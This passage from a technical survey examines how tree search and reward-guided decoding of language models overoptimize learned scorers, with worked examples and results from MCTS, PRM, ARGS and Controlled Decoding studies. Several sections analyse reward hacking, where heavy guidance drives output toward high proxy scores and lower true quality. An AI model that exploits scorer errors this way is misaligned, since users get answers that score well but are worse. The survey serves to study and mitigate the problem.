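Suppose a search must choose between two first steps. Every answer below the sound step scores 0.6. Answers below the weak step should score 0.3, and all of them do except the first one scored, which mistakenly gets 1.0. The search starts with one visit to each step, and c is 0.5.

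Both bonuses are then 0.42, so the weak step leads 1.42 to 1.02 and gets the third visit. The new answer scores 0.3, which cuts the weak step's average to 0.65. The sound step now leads 1.12 to 1.02 and gets the fourth visit, but the fifth goes to the weak step again. The table shows the position after 20 visits under different rules.

| Case | Visits to the weak step | Visits to the sound step | Final value of the weak step |
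|---|---|---|---|
| No scoring error | 3 | 17 | 0.30 |
| Average, with a new answer on every visit | 5 | 15 | 0.44 |
| Average, but the search can revisit the overrated answer | 17 | 3 | 0.96 |
| Maximum, with a new answer on every visit | 18 | 2 | 1.00 |

When each visit produces new answers, averaging dilutes the error, so the error causes only two extra visits. If the search takes the maximum instead, the error persists indefinitely.

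In the third case, the weak step leads to just two finished answers, one overrated at 1.0 and the other scored 0.3. The selection formula also operates below the weak step, so the search keeps returning to the overrated answer and records another 1.0 each time. These repeated scores keep the average high, because averaging dilutes an error only while the search keeps adding other evidence. A program can avoid this by visiting each finished answer only once.

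UCT's best-known guarantee is that, with unlimited visits, it identifies the action that is best according to the rewards it receives. If those rewards come from a learned scorer, the search converges on the action with the highest proxy score, so the guarantee does not protect against overoptimization.

The result also depends on how a program picks its final answer. In the second case, a program that picks the step with the higher average will take the sound one. A program that instead returns the highest-scoring answer found anywhere in the tree will return the overrated one, whatever its backup rule.

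### Between the average and the maximum

Averaging can also make the search miss good answers. Suppose nine completions of a prefix score 0.1 and the tenth scores 0.9, and all ten scores are accurate. The prefix averages 0.18 and ranks below one whose completions all score 0.3, even though only the first prefix leads to a good answer.

*Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2019) describes the trade-off as well known: the average underestimates a prefix's value and the maximum overestimates it. The paper proposes a power mean as a compromise. In the notation of *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026), slightly simplified, the value of a prefix is

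V = (Σₐ (nₐ/n) Qₐᵖ)^(1/p)

where nₐ is the number of visits to step a and n is their total. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. For one score of 1.0 and four of 0.3, as in the second case above, it gives 0.44 at p = 1, 0.52 at p = 2 and 0.67 at p = 4. No choice of p can separate a rare success from a rare scoring error, because both appear as one high score among low ones.

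The right rule therefore depends on how reliable a high score is. In their guide for practitioners, Wei and colleagues list averages or sums for mathematics with a learned scorer, and the maximum for code that can be run against tests. The user needs only one program that passes good tests, so there is little reason to lower its branch's score because other programs in the branch fail.

### Scoring the prefix or finishing the answer

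Scoring a prefix directly takes one call to the scorer, but the score is a prediction about text that doesn't exist yet. In a rollout, the base model finishes the answer first, so the scorer evaluates a complete solution. The coat tree from the first section illustrates the difference between the two methods.

| First step | Direct score | Average score of a rollout | Chance that a rollout is correct |
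|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 33% |
| C | 0.30 | 0.68 | 33% |

Rollouts correct the overrated score of prefix A, moving it from first place to last. They also inflate the score of C, because the scorer gives 0.95 to C1, a wrong answer. Evaluation by rollout replaces errors about prefixes with errors about finished answers. This helps if the scorer judges finished answers better than prefixes, but it requires generating much more text and adds noise, since one rollout from B might score 0.90 or 0.10.

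Some systems score a finished answer by its agreement with the other answers in the tree rather than with a learned scorer. This avoids a learned scorer's quirks but rewards any mistake that the base model makes often.

### Tree search against best-of-8

Cinquin and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of these designs. Their tree search uses rollouts and backs up the average PRM score of finished answers. They ran it on 23 sets of mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the base model and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the scorer.

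| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated, in millions | Runs that reached an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, last step's score | 72.7% | 82 | 98.2% |
| Beam search, 4 prefixes, cumulative score | 71.9% | 210 | 96.5% |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 | 97.9% |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 187 | 98.2% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 | 97.8% |
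| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 | 52.7% |

Greedy best-first search always extends the highest-scoring open prefix anywhere in the tree, so it can abandon a half-written solution whenever another prefix scores slightly higher. It reached an answer only about half the time, which probably explains most of its deficit. A variant meant to favour deeper prefixes reached only 48.1 percent.

Sampling 20 candidates per step instead of 6 to find a higher-scoring next step more than tripled the amount of generated text but did not improve accuracy either. Cinquin and colleagues also designed an adaptive method that keeps sampling candidates as long as the expected improvement, E[max(0, f − m)], exceeds a threshold, where f is the next candidate's score and m is the best score so far. This method reached 70.5 percent accuracy with a constant threshold and 71.4 percent with one that rose during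 the search.

They trace these results to how the PRM's reliability changes with depth. The correlation between its score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was also lower on problem sets unlike the PRM's training data, but this difference disappeared about 30 steps before the end, where the correlation was poor on every problem set.

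Part of this decline would occur even with a perfect value model, because the outcome is still uncertain early in a solution. If half of all early prefixes have a 60 percent chance of success and the other half 80 percent, perfectly accurate estimates would have a correlation of only 0.22 with the final result. The falling correlation is therefore weaker evidence of a badly trained PRM than Cinquin and colleagues suggest. Whatever the cause, early scores give the search less information about which branch will succeed.

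This helps explain why methods that rely on final scores held up better. Best-of-8 uses the PRM's scores when they are most informative. So does the tree search, which doesn't use intermediate scores to choose what to explore. Greedy search chooses each step by its immediate score, and its accuracy was significantly lower than that of best-of-8, though only by about one point. Beam search also uses intermediate scores, but it keeps four prefixes, so a step that scores poorly at first can still be kept.

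One outlier also lowers the tree search's average. On MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions, tree search scored 31.7 percent, while best-of-8 scored 74.0. Over the other 22 sets, the published figures average 73.0 percent for tree search and 72.6 for best-of-8. Tree search scored highest on six sets, more than any other method. The results are most fairly read as a tie, with tree search using much more compute. As noted in the first section, a tie at a single budget is not evidence of overoptimization.

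### Earlier evidence from games

In the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl found that minimax search, which assumes that both players choose their best moves, can choose worse moves when it looks further ahead. They found this in artificial games where the final positions had independent values. Suppose a search wrongly scores 10 percent of losing positions as wins. A player with two losing options then appears to have a winning move 19 percent of the time, and a player with ten appears to have one 65 percent of the time.

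The effect is uncommon in real games. Nguyen and Ramanujan recount that later work linked it to many available moves, coarse evaluations and neighbouring positions with unrelated values. In chess, neighbouring positions usually have similar values, so errors and true values don't behave like independent draws.

Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, found a related failure with learned values. They took Rainbow agents, which play Atari games by estimating the value of each action, and added an exhaustive search that returned the first action on the highest-valued path. The search used the real game emulator, so it predicted future states exactly. Even so, the agents often scored lower than they did without search, in some cases as low as random play.

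The failure came from states that the agent had rarely visited in training. In one frame of Breakout, the ball was falling and the agent correctly preferred to move left. A one-step search gave the state after "left" the lowest value of the four possible next states, so it chose right. The low value was accurate, since the agent was about to lose the game. The other three states were unfamiliar, and the agent overrated them. In Frostbite, where performance fell most, one-step search chose the same action as the agent in only 2 percent of states.

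Maximization bias explains why search favors actions whose values are estimated inaccurately. Suppose an agent has four actions, and the errors in its value estimates have a standard deviation of 1 after its usual action and 1.5 after the other three. At a depth of one, the usual action leads to a single state, so its estimate is right on average. If the other three actions are equally good and their errors are independent and normal with mean zero, the highest of their estimates is too high by about 0.85 × 1.5, or 1.27, on average. The search will often choose that action even when the usual one is better.

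The damage was worst at a search depth of one. Hallak and colleagues explain that a deeper search relies more on observed rewards and less on the estimate at the end. Their corrected version subtracts the estimated excess bias from every branch that departs from the agent's usual action. With this correction, scores rose steadily with depth, and at a depth of four they often more than doubled. In Asteroids, ordinary search did just as well as the corrected version. Agents trained with tree search from the start also generally improved with depth, because they had learned values for the states that the search reaches.

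*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern in a newer agent, MR.Q. Adding search made the agent overestimate values in nearly every environment and improved performance only in the one where overestimation was lowest. The accuracy of the agent's predictions about what would happen next did not explain the differences between environments.

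Errors in learned values can also make a search miss good moves without systematically inflating its value estimates. *Searching Beyond the Data* (2026) studies a program that picks teams for a multiplayer game, in simulated worlds where the true value of every team is known. Replacing the learned values with the true ones improved the chosen teams by 1.6 points on average, and by up to 6 points in some worlds. Yet the search's value estimates were, if anything, slightly too low, by 0.6 points.

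The same substitution can show when the scorer isn't causing the problem. Nguyen and Ramanujan tested UCT on artificial two-player games in which, at the harshest setting, all but one of the moves from a winning position lose. UCT often made good decisions with a tree of 100 positions and worse ones with 10,000. They prove that this can happen even with perfect evaluations if the search explores very widely. As the tree grows, the share of winning positions below a good move approaches the share below a bad one, so their average values no longer distinguish the two moves. The effect almost disappeared when only about half of the alternative moves lost.

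These games have an opponent, so the result may not carry over to writing a solution. But it does mean that a fall in accuracy with more tree search does not by itself prove that the search exploited its scorer. An experimenter would need to repeat the search with true values and see whether accuracy still falls.

### Where tree search came out ahead

In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues report that tree search was the most accurate method when computation was abundant. They compared it with beam search, best-of-n and majority voting, using PRMs they had trained on filtered step labels. As the number of generations per question grew, tree search stayed ahead, followed by beam search and then best-of-n. When the methods were given equal running time, best-of-n led at shorter times and tree search overtook it at longer ones.

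The comparison by running time is more persuasive, since methods with the same number of generations can produce very different amounts of text. But Chen and colleagues plot these results as curves and do not state the size of the lead. They also ran the search comparison on mathematics problems, although the study is partly about code.

For code, they tested how well PRMs choose among finished programs, which doesn't show whether tree search helps. With a 7B coding model on LiveCodeBench, majority voting solved 15.6 percent of problems, a PRM trained on code 18.7 percent and one trained on mathematics 22.6 percent. With QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, choosing with either PRM did no better on BigCodeBench than generating a single answer.

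The result does not directly contradict the tie that Cinquin and colleagues found, because the two studies used different PRMs and Chen and colleagues tested tree search at a range of budgets rather than one. The outcome may well depend on the quality of the scorer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* recommends tree search for complex problems only with a reward model that is at least 90 percent accurate. This threshold is a rough guide at best, because a scorer's accuracy on finished answers is a poor predictor of its accuracy ten steps earlier.

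### DeepSeek's attempt to train with tree search

DeepSeek tried to train a reasoning model with tree search and listed the attempt among its failures in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The method followed AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learns from its own searches. The model wrote its answers in tagged steps, and a search guided by a value model looked for solutions to training questions. DeepSeek then trained both the base model and the value model on the solutions from the search, and repeated the cycle.

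Two difficulties reinforced each other. Text has far more possible continuations at each step than chess, so the team capped the number of extensions per prefix, which could leave the search stuck on a mediocre approach. The value model guided every step, so its quality limited the quality of the solutions, and the team found it hard to train a sufficiently fine-grained one. Poor value estimates led to poor training data, and repeated rounds of search and training did not produce the continuing improvement they had in games.

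*DeepSeek-R1* gives a further reason in its discussion of reinforcement learning: models that reason at length often revise or contradict what they wrote earlier. This makes the final result harder to predict from a partial answer, since the model may later correct a mistake or abandon a promising start. Nearly all current models reason this way.

DeepSeek found that tree search can improve answers at inference time when paired with a pre-trained value model, but that repeated self-improvement through search remained difficult. The team gave no accuracy figures for the attempt and warned against treating it as proof that the approach cannot work, although the report is known as a verdict against tree search. The team also suggested that tree search could complement long reasoning, since even DeepSeek-R1 sometimes gets trapped in a wrong line of thought. On AIME 2024, majority voting over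 independent attempts raised the model's accuracy from 79.8 to 86.7 percent. Later work such as *DeepSearch* (2025) uses tree search during training, with rewards that a program can verify.

### Counting the same idea several times

In *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (November 2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues proposed a different explanation for tree search's modest gains. UCT sets its exploration bonuses by counting visits to each piece of text separately, even when two pieces express the same idea. In one of their search trees, the first branch solved the problem by substitution and had eight visits. The second used the same substitution in different words, and the third took a new approach. The second and third had one visit each, so UCT gave both the same bonus, nearly three times that of the first, although the second contained nothing new.

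They prove that counting equivalent wordings separately wastes effort. If every inferior strategy has m equivalent wordings, the reward lost to exploration is eventually m times as large as with shared counts. The proof assumes unlimited visits, but Wei and colleagues give 16 to 128 rollouts as typical for mathematics, so the real penalty could be quite different.

Their remedy estimates how familiar a text is. Each time the search reaches an internal representation (the numbers by which the base model encodes the text), the program pairs it with a new list of random +1s and −1s, and a small network learns to predict the list from the representation. After n encounters, the best prediction is the average of the n lists. The mean squared entry of that average is about 1/n, so its inverse estimates the number of encounters. Similar texts have similar representations, so encountering one also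 raises the estimated count for the other.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on five sets of competition problems.

| Training | Search at test time | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | None | 10.0 | 30.5 |
| Before reinforcement learning | Standard counts | 12.4 | 27.4 |
| Tree search with standard counts | Standard counts | 27.8 | 62.1 |
| Tree search with learned counts | Standard counts | 29.0 | 63.8 |
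| Tree search with learned counts | Learned counts | 32.8 | 66.5 |

Changing only the counts at test time, with the same trained model, added 3.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.7 for Qwen3-4B. The same change added about half a point on seven sets of questions that require looking up information. The search trees for those questions had fewer distinct branches, so there was less duplication to remove.

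The gains support the method more strongly than they support the diagnosis. The small network no longer learns at test time, so its counts reflect what the model encountered in training and do not grow as the search revisits an idea. The improvement at test time must therefore come mainly from a bonus for text that was unfamiliar in training, rather than from related branches in the current tree sharing their visits. A direct test of sharing found a modest effect. After 16 updates on one branch, the estimated counts rose by 5.5 percent for branches with the same reasoning and fell by 3.2 percent for branches with different reasoning.

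Duplicate branches could also magnify scoring errors. If a scorer overrates a faulty method, it will probably overrate every rewording of it, and the search will count one mistake as several independent successes. Sharing visit counts among the rewordings would reduce their exploration bonuses but would not correct their inflated values.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues did not test this, because at test time their search rewards answers that agree with the majority instead of using a learned scorer. With a PRM, a bonus for unfamiliar text might even backfire. Hallak and colleagues improved their Atari agents by penalizing unfamiliar branches, where learned values were least accurate, whereas the bonus steers the search towards them.

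## Token-by-token decoding steered by a reward or value model

Unlike tree search, which can leave one branch and return to another, token-level guidance writes a single answer without keeping alternatives, adjusting the base model's probabilities at every token. How strongly it optimizes therefore depends mainly on the guidance weight rather than the number of samples.

### The reweighting rule

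At each position, the program multiplies the base model's probability of a candidate token by an exponential factor, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π(z | s) = p(z | s) · exp(w · V(s, z)) / Z(s)

Here p(z | s) is the base model's probability of token z after prefix s, V(s, z) is the estimated value of the prefix after z is added, w is the guidance weight, and Z(s) is the normalizing sum. Taking logarithms gives the additive form from the first section, log p + w · V.

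Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, derive the rule from a trade-off. They look for the distribution π that maximizes

w · Σ π V − Σ π log(π / p)

where both sums run over the possible next tokens. The first sum is the expected value. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π departs from p. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The penalty is there because a language model that strays far from its usual output tends to get worse in other respects.

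To find the maximum, let π* be the reweighted distribution above. Since p · exp(wV) equals Z · π*, the objective equals log Z − Σ π log(π / π*). The term log Z does not depend on π, and the subtracted sum is a KL divergence, which is smallest when π = π*. So the rule solves the trade-off exactly for whatever values V it receives, even if errors in those values make it the wrong trade-off to solve.

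If one token's value is higher than another's by d, steering multiplies its odds against the other by exp(w · d). A low base probability therefore gives only limited protection. A token that is 100 times less probable than another under the base model becomes equally likely once w · d reaches 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose the base model can continue with any of three tokens. The numbers are invented.

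| Token | Base probability | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.69 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Better | 0.30 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Overrated | 0.01 | 2 | 0.1 |

The scorer ranks the first two tokens correctly and is badly wrong about the third, which the base model almost never writes. Applying the rule with increasing weights gives these averages:

| w | Chance of the overrated token | Expected proxy score | Expected true quality | KL divergence |
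|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 38% | 1.31 | 0.57 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 64% | 1.62 | 0.39 | 2.64 |

At first, most of the probability that leaves the plain token goes to the better one. True quality peaks at just over 0.70 near w = 1.5. As w increases further, the overrated token keeps gaining probability and becomes more likely than the better one at w = 3.4. The expected proxy score never falls as w increases, because its rate of change with w equals the variance of the score, which cannot be negative.

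Many programs pick the token with the highest total instead of sampling. In this example, they pick the plain token when the weight w is at most 0.83, the better token when w is between 0.83 and 3.4, and the overrated token when w is higher. Quality therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.9 at the first threshold and falls to 0.1 at the second, where a slight increase in w can cause the entire drop.

Limiting the choice to the base model's two most probable tokens would exclude the overrated token at every weight. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) shows why some such limit is necessary. It scores each token by dividing its probability under a model trained on human preferences by its probability under the same model before that training. A token that grammar requires may be very probable under both models, so its ratio is close to 1, while a rare token can have a large ratio by accident. Maximizing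 this ratio without constraints typically produces degenerate text.

### Exact values are harder to define than they look

Each token's value is known immediately in the example, but in real text it has to be predicted because it depends on the rest of the answer. Mudgal and colleagues use the usual target for a value model, which is the expected reward if the base model writes the rest.

Even perfect values of this kind do not produce the best distribution over whole responses, because the program will steer the later tokens too. Suppose token A always leads to a reward of 1, token B leads to 0 or 2 with equal chance, and the base model is equally likely to write either token. Both tokens have an expected reward of 1, so the rule leaves them at 50 percent each. Applying the same trade-off to whole responses at w = 2 gives B a probability of 79 percent. After B, a steered program would nearly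 always reach the reward of 2.

Token-by-token steering matches the whole-response solution when the value is (1/w) · log E[exp(w · r)], where r is the final reward and the average is over the base model's continuations. At w = 2, this value is 1 for A and 1.66 for B. Computing it exactly would require summing over every possible continuation, and their number grows exponentially with length. The whole-response solution is easier to approximate with finished answers. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, a relative of best-of-n that comes very close to that solution when rewards are uniformly distributed.

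### ARGS applies an ordinary reward model to prefixes

The easiest way to get values is to use an existing reward model. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses one trained on human preferences between pairs of finished answers. ARGS applies the additive rule to the base model's k most probable next tokens, with the reward model's score of each extended prefix as V. It then picks the token with the highest total or samples from the reweighted candidates.

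The experiment used LLaMA-7B and HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless replies. The reward model scored the human-preferred reply higher in 74.58 percent of validation pairs. With w = 1.5 and k = 10, the average reward was 19.56 percent higher than with ordinary greedy decoding, and GPT-4 rated the guided reply as better or equal in 64.33 percent of comparisons.

Both numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. The same reward model guided the text and measured the improvement. The win-or-tie rate counts ties in the method's favour, so a method no better than greedy decoding would still score above 50 percent.

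As the weight w increased, the average reward rose up to a point and then declined. Coherence, which Khanov and colleagues measured as the similarity in meaning between prompt and reply, held up at weights of 0.5 and 1 but got worse when w was too large. They suspect that a heavy weight favours short-term reward. Considering 40 candidates instead of 10 made little difference.

They chose w = 1.5 because it gave the highest average reward on validation data. This is risky. In the three-token example, it would lead a developer to choose the largest weight available, because the proxy score keeps rising long after quality starts to fall.

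### Do prefix scores from such a model mean anything?

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, object that a reward model trained on finished answers has learned nothing definite about prefixes. Its training minimizes

−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Only finished answers appear in this expression. Rashid and colleagues prove that a model can minimize it while giving any scores whatever to prefixes. Their extreme case is a reward model that outputs zero for every prefix and the correct reward once the last token is in place. Guided decoding would then match the base model's ordinary output at every token except the last.

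The proof shows what training permits but doesn't settle how trained reward models behave. A neural network uses the same parameters for long and short texts, so some of what it learns about finished answers may carry over to unfinished ones. To test this, Rashid and colleagues took 40 pairs of summaries, cut three quarters of them short at different points and asked two people which summary in each pair looked more promising. After ties were removed, the reward model agreed with the human choice as follows.

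| Share of the summary shown | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 100% | 80% |

We would expect this pattern from their theorem, but with about ten pairs in each row it could easily be chance. People also find it hard to compare unfinished summaries, so their judgments may account for part of the disagreement.

To fix this, they also train on prefixes. They cut both answers of a pair to the same length, label each prefix as its full answer was labeled, and minimize the same loss at many lengths. They prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, σ(r(a) − r(b)) is the probability that people prefer an answer beginning with a to one beginning with b, where r is the model's score. If a scores 1 higher than b, that probability is 73 percent.

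That probability describes the answers in the preference data, and the steered base model may continue the same prefix quite differently. The data also don't fit the task well, because decoding compares prefixes that differ only in their last token, while the two answers in a preference pair have usually diverged much earlier.

Rashid and colleagues evaluated their method, PARGS, with a different reward model from the one that guided it. The table gives average rewards for Reddit summaries, with GPT2-large as the base model, and for UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions, with Zephyr-7B.

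| Method | Reddit summaries | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 1.15 |

PARGS achieved higher reward than ARGS on both datasets, though the difference was not significant on HH dialogue (p = 0.46). GPT-4 also preferred PARGS. ARGS did much better than the unguided base model on the summaries, so its prefix scores were evidently not arbitrary on that task.

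With Zephyr-7B, best-of-10 performed far better than every token-level method, but it also uses more compute. In the dialogue experiments, where the reward model was about a twentieth of the base model's size, token-level guidance added about half the compute of ordinary decoding, while best-of-10 added nine times the compute of ordinary decoding.

### Controlled Decoding: tokens or blocks

Mudgal and colleagues instead train a value model, which they call a prefix scorer. One version, CD-FUDGE, learns from copied final rewards, as outcome-supervised value models do. The other, CD-Q, takes the target for an unfinished prefix from the scorer's own predictions one token later:

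target(s) = Σ p(z | s) · V(s, z)

The target comes from the reward model only at the end of a response. CD-Q can therefore learn from text that other models wrote, as long as it has access to the base model's probabilities.

The program can use the trained scorer to reweight every token by the rule above. Alternatively, it can sample K continuations of M tokens each from the base model, keep the highest-scoring one, and repeat. This blockwise method is a beam search of width 1 with steps of fixed length.

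Choosing among blocks limits the scorer in two ways that matter for overoptimization. The base model has written every block in full, so a token with a base probability of one in a million will almost never be on offer, however high its score. The scorer also intervenes less often and has more new text to judge each time. An upper bound on the KL divergence from the base model expresses this:

(log K − (K − 1)/K) · (number of blocks)

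| Block length in a 128-token answer | Selections | Bound for K = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (ordinary best-of-4) | 1 | 0.64 |
| 32 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 16 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 128 | 81.4 |

The last row greatly overstates the real distance, because four draws of a single token often give the same token. The bound still helps explain why blockwise selection needs few candidates. It is 2.9 both for best-of-50 and for three rounds with K = 6. When Mudgal and colleagues used reply length as the reward, blockwise selection with CD-Q and K = 6 matched best-of-50.

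They chose length because it leaves no gap between the proxy and true quality. On that task, reweighting every token also balanced reward and KL divergence better than the retraining methods they tried. On helpfulness and harmlessness, where the reward was a learned estimate, reweighting every token brought little improvement. Blockwise selection improved the replies substantially, but best-of-n did better.

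Even when comparing finished replies, the prefix scorers picked the one people preferred in only about 63 percent of test pairs, compared with 71 percent for the reward model they learned from. That seems accurate enough to choose among a few blocks but not to adjust every token. Shorter blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. Errors in the values can also accumulate over a long answer (covered in the next section).

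Part of the improvement in helpfulness came with longer replies. When Mudgal and colleagues added a penalty to keep the length unchanged, the win rate fell. They kept the KL divergence below 10 because earlier work had found clear signs of overfitting beyond that point. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about the effects of heavy guidance.

### The guidance weight against an independent judge

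Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested heavy guidance in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. They ran ARGS with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 HH-RLHF prompts at guidance weights of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, always picking the token with the highest total score. For 300 of the prompts, GPT-4 compared the guided reply with the same model's unguided reply.

At a weight of 0.5 there was no sign of overoptimization. At heavier weights the average reward kept climbing, but the win-or-tie rate against the unguided reply, as judged by GPT-4, fell below 40 percent. With 300 prompts the standard error is about 3 points, so chance can't explain the result, which meets the strict definition of overoptimization from the first section. GPT-4 is not a human reader, but a moderate change in its reliability would not turn a rate below 40 percent into a success.

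Wang and colleagues then capped the score of each candidate token at 5 or at 2. The caps lowered the average reward but raised the win-or-tie rate at heavier weights. With the cap at 2, the overoptimization disappeared over the whole range of weights.

The three-token example shows how a cap can do this. With scores capped at 1, the better token and the overrated one both score 1. Their odds then stay at 30 to 1 whatever the weight, and at w = 4 expected quality is 0.86 instead of 0.39. More generally, if all scores lie between 0 and B, reweighting can change the odds between two tokens by at most a factor of exp(w · B). At a weight of 2, that factor is about 55 for B = 2 and about 22,000 for B = 5, so it is not surprising that only the tighter cap removed the problem. (The caps in the experiment limited high scores only, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to them.)

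A cap also erases real differences between good candidates. On SHP, another preference dataset, capping barely changed the average reward of ARGS (3.29, compared with 3.26 without the cap), but it reduced that of Controlled Decoding from 3.10 to 2.96, close to the base model's 2.95. Wang and colleagues regard this reduction as a loss of performance. However, the same reward model both guided and scored the text, and in their own sweep lower rewards came with better replies.

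Their alternative treats reward design as a Stackelberg game, in which the leader first commits to a reward to pass on and the steered model, as the follower, responds to it. In their example, the base model gives a politically slanted answer 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent, and the user values these at 1 and 2. Guidance with these true values and a weight of 1 raises the neutral answer's probability to only 23 percent. Passing on rewards of 0 and 3 instead raises it to 69 percent.

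With more than two answers, the best reward between 0 and B is B for every answer above a certain threshold and 0 for every answer below it. In practice, Wang and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth curve. GPT-4 rated replies under this scheme at least as good as those under ordinary guidance in 59 to 75 percent of comparisons, depending on the setting. The comparisons used weights below the point where overoptimization begins, so they don't show that the scheme makes heavier weights safe. The derivation also assumes that the reward model accurately measures what the user wants. The threshold corrects a bias in the base model, and only the limit B protects against errors in the reward model.

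They also found that adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score barely affected ARGS. The noise-free reward of its replies fell from 3.23 to 3.14 on one dataset and rose from 3.26 to 3.31 on another. Reward models often disagreed with each other, however. Given ten replies to the same prompt, the model that guided Qwen and another public reward model, UltraRM, chose the same best reply for only 19.7 percent of prompts, compared with 10 percent by chance. Systematic errors of this kind are more dangerous than noise because they push every token in the same direction.

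### When the reward falls too

Wang and colleagues distinguish overoptimization, which they call reward hacking, from what they call over-steering. In over-steering, the output degenerates as described in the first section, and the reward falls too. Khanov and colleagues saw a decline in reward at heavy weights that fits this description.

For a single token, a heavier weight cannot lower the expected score. If V were the exact expected reward and the program sampled from the whole vocabulary, no reweighting step would lower the expected outcome, so the average reward of finished answers could not fall below the unguided level. If it does, either the prefix scores predict the final reward badly or the way the program picks tokens is lowering the reward.

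Controlled Decoding with Llama3-8B-Instruct seems to suffer from bad prefix scores. When Wang and colleagues trained its value function on one reward model's ratings, the average reward dropped noticeably even at small weights. Results were steadier with UltraRM's ratings, but the best weight raised the average reward by only 0.06, and doubling the training data did not help. ARGS, which needs no value function, raised the same base model's average reward from −0.24 to 1.87. Rashid and colleagues also found that ARGS scored much higher than Controlled Decoding on summaries, at 1.57 against 0.32. Their theoretical objection to ARGS is sound, but in both studies a reward model that was not trained to score prefixes guided decoding better than a value function that was.

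*TESS 2* (2025) describes a diffusion language model that follows the gradient of a reward model, the direction in which the reward rises fastest. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, a guidance weight of 0.25 improved the result by 3 points. Much larger weights produced nonsense, mostly dashes, that the reward model still rated highly. Those high ratings make this a case of overoptimization, even though the text looks like the product of over-steering.

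### How heavy a weight is too heavy

The most detailed recent sweep of the reward weight comes from *SyRuP*, a method for making models follow system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives before a conversation. It adds a learned reward to the base model's token scores, along with the change in each token's score that the system prompt causes. The table shows results for different weights on the learned reward, with the other weight fixed at 2. GPT-4o-mini graded the replies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 1 to 5.

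| Weight of the learned reward | Average grade |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.95 |
| 0.05 | 3.96 |
| 0.10 | 3.90 |
| 0.20 | 3.60 |
| 0.50 | 2.15 |
| 1.00 | 1.42 |

Without guidance, the base model averaged 3.25 on the full benchmark. A weight ten times the best one therefore lowered grades far more than the best one raised them. The sweep results don't include the replies' rewards, so we can't tell whether the replies exploited the scorer or just became incoherent. The number of candidate tokens mattered much less, with grades staying between 3.89 and 3.96 for 3 to 100 candidates.

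The best weight here was 0.05, while Khanov and colleagues used 1.5. These weights are not comparable, because a weight's effect depends on the scale of the scores. If a reward model's outputs doubled, half the weight would have the same effect. A developer who replaces the scoring model therefore has to tune the weight again. KL divergence is a better basis than the weight for comparing methods.

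Even with a fixed scale, the right weight depends on how good the scorer is. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) varies the scorer's quality in visual question answering, using proxy rewards of known accuracy. The base model was right 63.4 percent of the time when it sampled its answers and 66.1 percent when it took the most probable one. Following an inaccurate proxy alone quickly brought accuracy down to the proxy's level. When the researchers tuned the weight on 200 questions with known answers, the best weight was zero for proxies that were right 40 percent of the time or less. Above that, some guidance helped even when the proxy was less accurate than the base model, presumably because the two made different mistakes.

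Guidance can also get stronger while its weight stays the same. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) varies the number of times the text is adjusted towards a higher reward, from one to five. More adjustments raised the reward but led to reward hacking beyond a certain point. That point differed between datasets, but the pattern was similar for reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

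Comparisons at a single weight give mixed results for ARGS. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) tested it with two base models, each paired with a reward model of similar size. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, as well as HH-RLHF prompts, for which Gemini graded the replies.

| Base model and method | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge | HH-RLHF grade |
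|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no guidance | 44.1% | 84.0% | 8.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARGS | 51.4% | 92.0% | 8.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, best-of-64 | 52.5% | 92.8% | 8.67 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, no guidance | 39.5% | 80.0% | 7.66 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARGS | 37.3% | 84.0% | 8.09 |
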